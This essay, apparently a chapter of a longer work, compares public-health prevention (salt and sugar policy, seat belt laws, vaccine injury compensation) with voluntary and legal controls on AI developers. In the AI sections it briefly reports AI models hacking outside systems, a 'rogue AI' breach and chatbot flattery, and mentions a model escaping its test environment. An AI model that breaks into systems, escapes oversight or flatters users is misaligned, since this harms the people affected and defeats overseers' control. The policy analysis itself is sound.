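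The British scheme has stayed voluntary. By January 2026 it had 108 targets covering restaurants and takeaways as well as shops (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*).

### Legal limits and a levy

In 2013 South Africa set compulsory salt limits for foods such as bread, breakfast cereal and processed meat, with a first deadline in 2016 and stricter limits due in 2019. *The Sodium Content of Processed Foods in South Africa during the Introduction of Mandatory Sodium Limits* (Peters and colleagues, 2017) found that 67% of the products covered were at or below the first limit. About half of the rest were less than 25% over it. A law gives every company the same deadline, including those that would never have joined a voluntary scheme, but someone still has to test the food and penalise companies that break the limits.

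Britain tried a different approach with sugary drinks. The Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which ministers announced in 2016 and introduced in April 2018, charges manufacturers and importers according to how much sugar a drink contains. At the original rates, they paid nothing on a drink with less than 5 grams per 100 ml, 18p a litre from 5 grams, and 24p a litre from 8 grams. A company that sold 100 million litres a year of a drink with 10 grams could save £24 million a year by cutting the sugar to just under 5 grams.

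Many companies changed their recipes before the soft drinks levy took effect. *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough and colleagues, 2020) estimated that by February 2019 only 15% of the drinks studied were above the 5-gram threshold, compared with an expected 49% without the levy.

The levy doesn't require companies to reach an agreement or trust their rivals. A company that cuts sugar saves the money whatever the others do, and one that refuses has to pay the levy. In terms of the bakery example, the levy adds a fixed sum to the financial benefit of prevention.

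The government also set voluntary sugar targets in the same period, asking companies to cut the sugar in foods such as biscuits, cakes and breakfast cereals by 20% by 2020. Its final report, *Sugar reduction: industry progress 2015 to 2020*, found a fall of 3.5% in products from shops, against 46% in drinks subject to the levy. Numerical targets and a public monitor therefore did not ensure success without a penalty. But part of the gap arises because sugar is much harder to remove from a biscuit, where it provides bulk and texture, than from a drink, where a sweetener can replace it.

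### What AI companies promised in 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having their models tested before release, protecting the trained models' files (the "weights") from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

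In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used public evidence to score all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of the promised work. A company may have excellent security and prefer not to describe it, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The commitments were too vague for an outsider to assess conduct much better, whereas the FSA could check a loaf's salt content against a numerical target.

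### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord's title does not refer only to AI that surpasses people.

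The accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and should prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and oversee the repairs. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

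The outside auditor and the board committee address a real weakness, which is that executives can ignore internal warnings. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) mentions a *New York Times* report, published the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, another internal team might have been ignored too. An auditor who reports to independent directors is harder to ignore, though directors also have a duty to the company and its owners.

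The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but sets no date or condition for doing so.

The accord's supporters see its modest terms as a strength. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", and not all the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants development to slow down, signed it and also called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

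There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Stricter terms might have lost signatures, and an accord that two of six rivals refused to sign would have put the others at a competitive disadvantage. Legislators could also learn from the audits which controls are practical. The British salt programme began with voluntary targets and tightened them later.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan argues that it will not slow development, even if its four layers are made compulsory. Audits might make safety research more productive, but in Gan's model developers respond to the lower risk by speeding up, which cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. The accord does not claim to limit speed, and Gan's model does not measure how well audits work. Audits could still prevent a good deal of harm by catching a model that is about to escape its test environment.

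The accord also reflects which risks had recently been in the news. Several signatories had disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems, and the accord directly addresses hacking, along with biological and chemical threats. The risks Mascellino lists do not include distress among chatbot users. A company could count flattery as a failure to behave as intended, but nothing obliges it to, and it could probably satisfy all four layers without measuring flattery.

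No audit under the accord appears to have become public by early December 2026. Gan points out that the companies do not have to publish the results, so some audits may have taken place.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is an obstacle to stronger agreements between AI developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competition. Separately, users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (2026).

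British food companies had less need to make a deal with each other because the FSA consulted them and then set the salt targets itself. If a government set limits for AI, developers could also have less need to make a deal among themselves.

### What AI agreements lack

| Arrangement | Target | Who checks | Cost of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK salt programme, 2003–2010 | Salt level for each type of food | The FSA, with public results | Bad publicity and possible legislation |
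| Responsibility Deal, from 2011 | Similar salt targets | Largely the companies, alongside national urine surveys | Little |
| South African limits | Legal maximum for each type of food | The state | Legal penalties |
| Sugary drinks levy | Sugar thresholds | The tax authority | Up to 24p a litre at the original rates |
| AI commitments of 2023 | Broad promises | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
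| White House accord, 2026 | Four layers of control, with standards to follow | Outside auditors, with no duty to publish | Bad publicity |

A measurable target may be the hardest of these to supply. The FSA measured salt, which itself raises blood pressure, so a company could improve its figures only by improving its food. AI tests are less direct. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed, and a developer that trained its model to pass a particular test might change little else.

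Crude targets can still be useful, and some are possible for diffuse harms. A regulator could set a maximum rate of flattery in conversations about relationships, for example, and lower it every two years. Anthropic's published rate is a rough guide to where such a target might start. The regulator would need fresh test conversations each time so that developers could not prepare for them. It would also need to check separately that chatbots had not become needlessly harsh or unhelpful.

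Neutral monitoring is easier to arrange for products on sale than for work inside a company. Anyone can buy a loaf and test it, and Transluce tested released chatbots in a similar way. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model this way, or see how fast a company is training the next one. Agreements about catastrophic risk therefore depend on developers or governments granting access.

The US government has arranged some access of its own, but in private. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of the most advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates in September, asked Trump to publish that framework. Confidential review can protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but it cannot put public pressure on a company that does badly, and voluntary agreements depend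 mostly on that pressure.

The threat of legislation is also weak while the president says that companies should regulate themselves. That could change quickly after an election or a serious accident. Until then, a developer deciding whether to spend money on reducing a harm that its users barely notice is like the bakery with an industry-wide target and nothing to fear from missing it.

The salt programme's urine surveys showed whether people were eating less salt, whatever companies did to individual products. AI still has no equivalent, and even a strict agreement would not provide one. A government could start a survey of AI use and health without any developer's cooperation. Starting sooner would give it a better record of conditions before any new rule took effect.

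## Seat belts: making prevention compulsory

Cars had seat belts for years before most drivers would wear them, and advertising campaigns did little to change that. Governments eventually made wearing them compulsory. Seat belts are one of Rose's examples. A belt mainly protects its wearer, so the fact that some of the benefit goes to others cannot explain why so many people left them off.

### One trip and forty thousand trips

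Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, estimated that an American's chance of dying on any one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and that the chance of an injury that disabled someone beyond the day of the accident was about 1 in 100,000. Someone who thinks about one trip at a time may reasonably feel that a belt is not worth the trouble. Each safe trip without a belt seems to confirm this, since it saved a little effort and did no harm.

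Americans made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 over 50 years. If accidents strike at random, the chance of at least one over that time is

1 − (1 − *p*)^40,000

where *p* is the risk per trip. This gives a 1.1% chance of death and a 33% chance of a disabling injury. Laboratory studies suggested that belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents, according to Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. A belt worn on every trip would therefore save the life of roughly 1 person in 200. The other 199 would fasten it 40,000 times without needing it to survive, though it would spare some of them an injury.

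Slovic and colleagues tested whether presenting the risk over a lifetime of driving changes people's minds about seat belts. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper and divided them at random. One group saw the risks of a single trip and read that wearing a belt was unlikely to be worth the effort. The other saw the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips and read that it was likely to be worth it. Only 10% of the single-trip group expected the information to change their use of belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. A law requiring belts or air bags was supported by 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

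The two groups also read opposite advice, so we can't tell how much effect the figures had on their own. The researchers didn't check whether anyone later wore a belt more often, and they doubted that good intentions would last through thousands of safe trips.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that people respond more to how likely a loss is than to how bad it would be. Participants in a farm management game could insure against five hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500.

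| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Share who bought insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Players were least likely to insure against the rarest loss, even though they would have lost the farm. Slovic and colleagues concluded that vivid descriptions of accidents will not persuade people who regard an accident as practically impossible. This may partly explain why human extinction ranked last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI.

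A chatbot's risks can also look different over a longer period. Sharma and colleagues rated about 1 conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. For someone who has ten conversations a week, the formula above gives a 33% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. That figure overstates the risk for most people because the risk is uneven across users. It is far higher for someone who discusses a suspected conspiracy every night than for someone who uses a chatbot only for programming, who faces almost none.

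### What the laws did

In December 1984 New York became the first American state to require seat belts, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed such a law. Some states chose primary enforcement, which lets police stop and fine a driver for not wearing a belt. Others chose secondary enforcement, which lets police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence.

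Cohen and Einav used the different dates of these laws to estimate their effects between 1983 and 1997. They looked only at the changes in belt use that followed from the laws. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths can make belts look useless or even harmful.

In states without a law, an average of 30% of people in front seats wore belts. A law with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and one with primary enforcement raised it by about 22. Cohen and Einav estimated that increasing national use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the federal government had expected. One possible reason for the difference is that cautious people, who have fewer serious accidents, are more likely to obey a belt law.

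Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Primary laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%, and the reduction lasted. The estimated reduction from secondary laws was about 4% with the original method, but close to zero with a newer method that allows the laws' effects to vary by state and year.

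Cohen and Einav predicted that 500 to 1,200 more people would survive each year if all the states with secondary enforcement switched to primary. Many states did switch, but Anderson and colleagues found no clear further fall in deaths from the change in their main estimates. The case for primary enforcement therefore rests more on comparisons with having no law.

### Whether belted drivers take more risks

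In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer will drive less carefully. If he was right, a seat belt law could shift some of the danger from people in cars to people outside them.

Seat belts can affect the safety of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists only by changing how other people drive, so deaths in these groups are a test of whether belts change driving. Cohen and Einav found no significant change in these deaths when belt use rose. Anderson and colleagues mostly found none either, but when they gave more weight to states with larger populations, three of four estimates linked the switch from secondary to primary enforcement with more deaths outside cars.

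Even if that result is real, the laws probably saved lives overall. In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. A 5% fall in deaths inside cars would mean 1,750 fewer deaths a year, while a 5% rise in deaths outside them would mean 250 more.

AI developers may compensate more than drivers do, because they compete on speed. In Gan's model, developers respond to better safety by moving faster, but nobody has tested this on real developers the way Cohen and Einav tested Peltzman's theory on drivers.

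### Whether it is fair to compel everyone

The philosopher Stephen John, writing for Cambridge Public Health, recalls a talk in which an eminent epidemiologist praised Rose's population strategy. Afterwards the speaker complained to John that the police had fined a friend for driving "just over 80" on a motorway. He asked why they bothered with people like his friend instead of boy racers.

John thinks the speaker's reaction reveals a real moral conflict rather than a failure to do the arithmetic. We have reason to save as many people as possible, but we also have reason to help those in the greatest danger, and sometimes we can't do both. *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) discusses an example from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Alice will die unless she gets all five available tablets. Five other people each have a one-in-five chance of dying, and one tablet each would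 remove that risk. Either choice saves one life on average, but Daniels believes we have a stronger duty to Alice.

Contractualists judge a compulsory measure by asking whether anyone could reasonably object to it. They compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. In *ex ante* contractualism, the strength of a person's objection depends on the risks and benefits they face beforehand, not on what later happens to them.

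Seat belts pass this test easily. If fastening a belt takes five seconds, doing it for 40,000 trips takes about 2.3 days in total and gives a person a 1-in-200 chance of being saved. If being saved means another 30 years of life, that chance adds about 55 days of life on average. Almost everyone is better off accepting the inconvenience, and the main remaining objection is about liberty. Kent Pullen, a state senator in Washington, accepted in 1985 that a belt law would save lives but opposed it because he thought freedom mattered more.

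Thompson (2016) argues in *Rose's Prevention Paradox* that the important feature of such cases is that each person's costs and benefits are weighed against each other. Thompson concludes that governments can sometimes be right not to adopt a preventive measure, even one that would greatly benefit the community.

Suppose, for example, that a device limiting every car to a very low speed would prevent all deaths among drivers but add an hour a day to their travel. Over 50 years, each driver would lose about 760 days to avoid a 1.1% chance of death. If each death avoided saves 30 years of life, avoiding that risk is worth about 125 days. Leaving pedestrians aside, the device is not worth it for any driver, and so not for drivers as a group, even though it would save thousands of lives.

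But judging a policy only by each person's prior risk can have troubling results. Kelleher describes a thought experiment by Tony Hope in which a rescue party tries to save a trapped miner. With 100 rescuers, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. With 100,000, each has only a 1-in-10,000 chance. Anyone who has decided to help would prefer to join the larger party. But about ten of its members will die to save one miner, whereas the smaller party will probably lose nobody.

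Kelleher points out that Hope's rescuers take on a new risk, whereas a government that pays for treatment instead of prevention leaves people with a risk they already had. Kelleher still agrees with Hope that reducing each person's risk by only a tiny amount does not make prevention less valuable. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, takes a middle position, finding that *ex ante* contractualism matches our intuitions in many such cases but doubting that it can match all of them or supply a complete ethics of risk.

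Thompson's argument gives an AI developer little reason to refuse a safety measure. Most of the benefit would go to other people, so the developer can't claim to be deciding about its own welfare. A rule for developers is also less paternalistic than a seat belt law, because it mainly stops companies from harming others.

The argument applies better to the people who use AI. A filter that makes a chatbot slightly less useful for everyone to protect a few people in crisis is like a seat belt if any user might one day be in crisis. Users who are sure they never will be see it differently, because they would be giving something up for other people, as many did in the pandemic lockdowns that *Costa, cancer and coronavirus* (John and Curran, 2021) examines from a contractualist point of view. Few people can be sure, since a bereavement or a divorce can change anyone's state of mind, but the loss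 of usefulness still has to be small.

### What AI law requires

American states have written binding rules for AI developers, while the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. The best known of these rules is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53. It covers companies that train frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

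Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part.

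According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, and must not stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require the largest AI developers to publish and follow risk management plans and to report safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add detailed rules, which may let New York respond to changes in AI without passing another law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*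 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, including American ones, to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must also test those models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California makes developers publish theirs.

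| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
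| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The paper argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, and waiting could leave people exposed, so the law makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use later.

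State AI laws may not survive federal opposition. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York went ahead with its amendments three months later.

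A single national standard would be easier for companies to follow than 50 state standards, and it would apply equally to every American competitor. But if Congress overrode the state laws and set a weak standard or none, it would remove most of the binding duties that American developers now have.

### What a million-dollar penalty can do

The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. For a company that only just counts as large under the law, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would take in $1 million in 26 minutes. The EU's maximum penalty for the same developer would be $600 million.

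The penalty also looks small beside the cost of serious precautions. In the earlier example, the developer that bears 3% of a $1 billion loss would be $20 million worse off if it took the precaution, so even a $1 million fine that it was certain to receive would not change its decision. Legislators in both states considered higher penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's amendments cut its maximum penalties by 90%.

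Small fines can work when obeying the law takes little time or money. Suppose a driver who never wears a belt gets a $50 fine once every two years. At 800 trips a year, that comes to about three cents a trip, which may be enough to persuade someone to spend five seconds buckling up. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents also cost a large company fairly little, so SB 53's penalties may be enough to make companies do both. They are much less likely to make a developer delay a profitable model. However, penalties could add up across several violations, and bad publicity might cost a company more than the fines.

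Another weakness of SB 53 is that it gives the state more to enforce against a company that makes ambitious promises than against one that makes modest ones. This is because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. By contrast, Britain's salt targets set the same standard for every bakery, so a company could not make its task easier by promising less.

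Enforcement also depends on whether the state can detect violations. A police officer can see an unbelted driver, but nobody outside a developer can easily tell whether it ran the tests it promised. Unless officials inspect companies themselves, they will learn of most violations from the companies' own reports, from whistleblowers, or after something has gone wrong, which is closer to secondary than to primary enforcement. No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months.

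California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both, considers the gap a mistake. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, which may explain why the law did not cover a breach that injured nobody.

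A law that requires reports only after harm has occurred loses much of the value of reporting, because near misses are more common than disasters and each one can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Developers may object that reporting every minor failure would overwhelm officials with paperwork, and *Trust but Verify* identifies how to sort incident reports as one of the choices California still has to make.

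Some Californian politicians want the state to go further. The proposed Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026) describes a proposal by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator to set "speed limits" on AI development. Outside auditors would make violations easier to detect, and a speed limit would address the race between developers, which transparency rules don't stop. However, a limit in California alone might move some development elsewhere unless it also applied to models sold in the state.

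### Who the law should bind

Seat-belt laws cover almost everyone who travels by car, whereas the state AI laws place most of their duties on a few large companies. Whether this narrower focus is sensible depends on where the risk comes from.

Suppose five large developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and 200 smaller ones each have a 0.01% chance. At those rates, we should expect five disasters per century from the large developers and two from the small ones. A law that binds only the large developers would cover 71% of the risk and spare 200 companies the expense of complying.

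Now suppose each smaller developer's chance is 0.1%. Each would still be ten times safer than a large developer, but the 200 together would cause 20 disasters in a century. The same law would leave out 80% of the risk. Rose's figures on Down's syndrome follow the same pattern.

The risk of losing control of AI is probably more like the first example at present, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. It could become more like the second as training gets cheaper and more companies release powerful models that anyone can download. California has prepared for some change by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update certain definitions in the law.

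Revenue is also an imperfect guide to danger. New York's amendments replaced a definition of "large" based on computing power with one based on revenue, so a company that trains a very capable model but sells little can avoid the heaviest duties. The revenue threshold does protect small companies from costs they cannot easily bear. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 20% at one earning $10 million. Lighter duties for small developers, such as California's basic report, are a reasonable compromise.

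The size threshold is less of a problem than it may seem for distress among chatbot users, because many of the people harmed use the same few chatbots and a law can protect them by changing those products. Air bags similarly protect people who would never fasten a seat belt. Slovic and colleagues thought that strictly enforced belt laws or devices like air bags might be the only way to protect most motorists.

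SB 53 does not cover most of this distress because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different towns over a year, no single incident would come close to the threshold. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes a model's reach and its effects on public health, so regulators could use it against a small harm repeated across millions of users.

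Even a broader version of these laws would not cover some diffuse harms. The medical software that underestimated how ill Black patients were did not need a frontier model, and the hospitals that used it were not AI developers. Rules for hospitals, insurers and employers would have to address such harms, because the choice of software and how people use it can matter as much as the model.

For chatbots, California could keep its revenue threshold and add together harms that share a cause, even when they happen months apart. Regulators already do this for cars. A brake defect that kills drivers one at a time can lead to a recall, although no single crash is a catastrophe.

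## Childhood vaccines: liability, compensation and public money

Unlike a seat belt, a vaccine against a contagious disease has large benefits for people other than its user. Vaccination also depends on companies that are willing to sell products for healthy children and face the consequences when a child is injured. The United States changed its liability law to keep those companies in the vaccine market, so its experience is relevant to what AI developers should pay for.

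### How the personal benefit shrinks

Suppose that each case of a disease would infect 15 other people if nobody were immune, which is roughly true of measles. Suppose also that the vaccine always works, protection lasts for life and people mix evenly. In the standard model of such a disease, once infections have settled at a steady level, an unvaccinated child's chance of ever catching it is

1 − 1 / (15 × (1 − *v*))

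where *v* is the share of children vaccinated. At 93.3% coverage the chance reaches zero and the disease dies out.

Until then, every 100 extra vaccinations prevent 100 infections, whatever the coverage. What changes is who avoids them.

| Share already vaccinated | Infections prevented among the 100 children | Infections prevented among other people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 7 |
| 50% | 87 | 13 |
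| 80% | 67 | 33 |
| 90% | 33 | 67 |
| 93% | 5 | 95 |

Parents in a well-vaccinated town are right to think their child is unlikely to catch the disease. They may underestimate the vaccine because they do not see the cases it prevents, but better information would not remove the problem.

Suppose each family would pay $1,000 to avoid a case of the disease and $400 to avoid the time, discomfort and worry of vaccination. Self-interested parents would stop vaccinating at about 89% coverage, when an unvaccinated child's risk of catching the disease falls to 40%. About 4,400 of every 100,000 children would still catch it. If the burden of vaccination were equivalent to only $100, coverage would reach 92.6% and about 740 of every 100,000 children would catch the disease. Reducing the burden can therefore close most of the gap, but some parents would still need another reason to vaccinate.

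### Public purchase, school rules and payments

The US government lowers the cost of vaccination by buying vaccines itself. The Vaccines for Children programme, which Congress created in 1993 after a resurgence of measles, supplies free vaccines to about half of American children, including those without insurance.

States also require certain vaccines for school entry, though many allow exemptions. In 2016, California stopped accepting new exemptions for personal beliefs. The share of California children starting kindergarten with all required vaccines rose from about 90% in 2014–15 to about 95% in 2017–18. Schools also became stricter about incomplete records in those years, so the change in the law probably explains only part of the rise.

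Paying people directly to get vaccinated has a smaller but well-measured effect. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, ran a randomised trial with 8,286 Swedish adults under 50. An offer of about $24 raised the share vaccinated within 30 days by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6%. Most of those who received the money would have been vaccinated anyway, so the payments amounted to about $430 for each additional person vaccinated. This money goes from taxpayers to other citizens, though, so society does not lose it.

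The same trial tested a direct appeal to the benefit to others, in which some participants had to list four people who would benefit from their vaccination. This increased the number who said they intended to get the vaccine, but Campos-Mercade and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in the number who did.

A larger payment does not always work better. In a trial in rural Ghana, *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting*, cash raised confirmed vaccination by 6.3 percentage points, and 20 cedis had a larger effect than 60. A research review, *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, found little evidence that payment discourages vaccination, although some critics worry that it makes people suspicious of a vaccine or less willing to take it unpaid. These trials involved adults during a pandemic, and parents may respond differently to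 payments for routine childhood vaccines.

### Why Congress protected the makers

In the early 1980s American parents began to sue the makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP, which they believed had caused brain damage. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Parents had filed only nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. The Court also observed that vaccines had been so successful that people no longer feared the diseases and worried more about the side effects.

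Full liability can drive a useful product off the market because the maker pays for the harm it causes but cannot charge for all its benefits. Suppose a vaccine earns its maker $1 a dose and prevents $500 of illness, mostly among people who did not buy it. If one dose in a million leads to a $3 million award, liability costs $3 a dose. The maker will stop selling the vaccine unless it can raise the price by at least $2, even though the vaccine's benefits to society far exceed its harms.

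Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes the claims process. Anyone seeking more than $1,000 for an injury must first file a claim against the government. A court officer called a special master decides the claim, and the injured person does not have to prove that the maker did anything wrong. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the person must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

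People who win can receive medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain, but not punitive damages. The estate of a person who died receives $250,000. People can reject the decision and sue the vaccine's maker, but the Act limits those suits and generally rules out damages for unavoidable side effects. A tax of $0.75 on each dose pays for the awards.

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate programme that covers emergency medical products. The two programmes have treated claimants differently, according to figures from HRSA, the federal agency that helps run both (*Data & Statistics*, 2026; *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data*, 2026).

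| | 1986 programme, to August 2026 | Emergency programme, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Found eligible for compensation | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (2%) |

The 1986 programme has paid out about $5.7 billion, including lawyers' fees. The average award to an injured person or their family was about $378,000. HRSA says that roughly one person received compensation for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its totals of 11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses work out to nearly two per million. Neither figure is the true rate of injury, because about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury, and some injured people never file a claim.

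### Pressure on the fund in 2025 and 2026

The programme has slowed as claims have increased. People filed 1,301 claims in the 2025 fiscal year, 62% more than ten years earlier, and more than 3,400 were pending at the end of the year. The law still allows only eight special masters, and a decision typically takes two to three years.

The programme also faces political pressure from Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office. *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes his changes. In his first year he dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. In January 2026 the government stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those against flu and rotavirus. A federal court blocked key parts of the changes in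 March.

In October Kennedy opened a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination. The government also plans to pay doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). Better reporting could reveal real dangers, but a report shows only that a problem followed a vaccine. Paying for reports will also increase their number whether or not injuries become more common.

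A change to the list of injuries would be a larger threat to the fund. Kennedy can amend the list, though opponents could challenge him in court. The Congressional Research Service mentions press speculation that he may add autism, which extensive research has not linked to vaccines. If 10,000 more families qualified each year and received the 2025 average of about $138,000, the added cost would be about $1.4 billion a year, while the tax brings in roughly $220 million. A fund that pays without proof of fault therefore needs a list of injuries that follows the evidence.

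### Whether protection makes companies careless

Critics of the Act argue that a company has less reason to improve a vaccine if the company does not pay for the injuries. The tax is the same however safe the vaccine is, so a company that halves its vaccine's injury rate pays no less tax.

In *Bruesewitz*, a majority of the Supreme Court held that the Act bars suits claiming that a maker should have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that this left nobody to ensure that companies kept up with scientific advances. The majority replied that Congress had given federal agencies the job of promoting safer vaccines.

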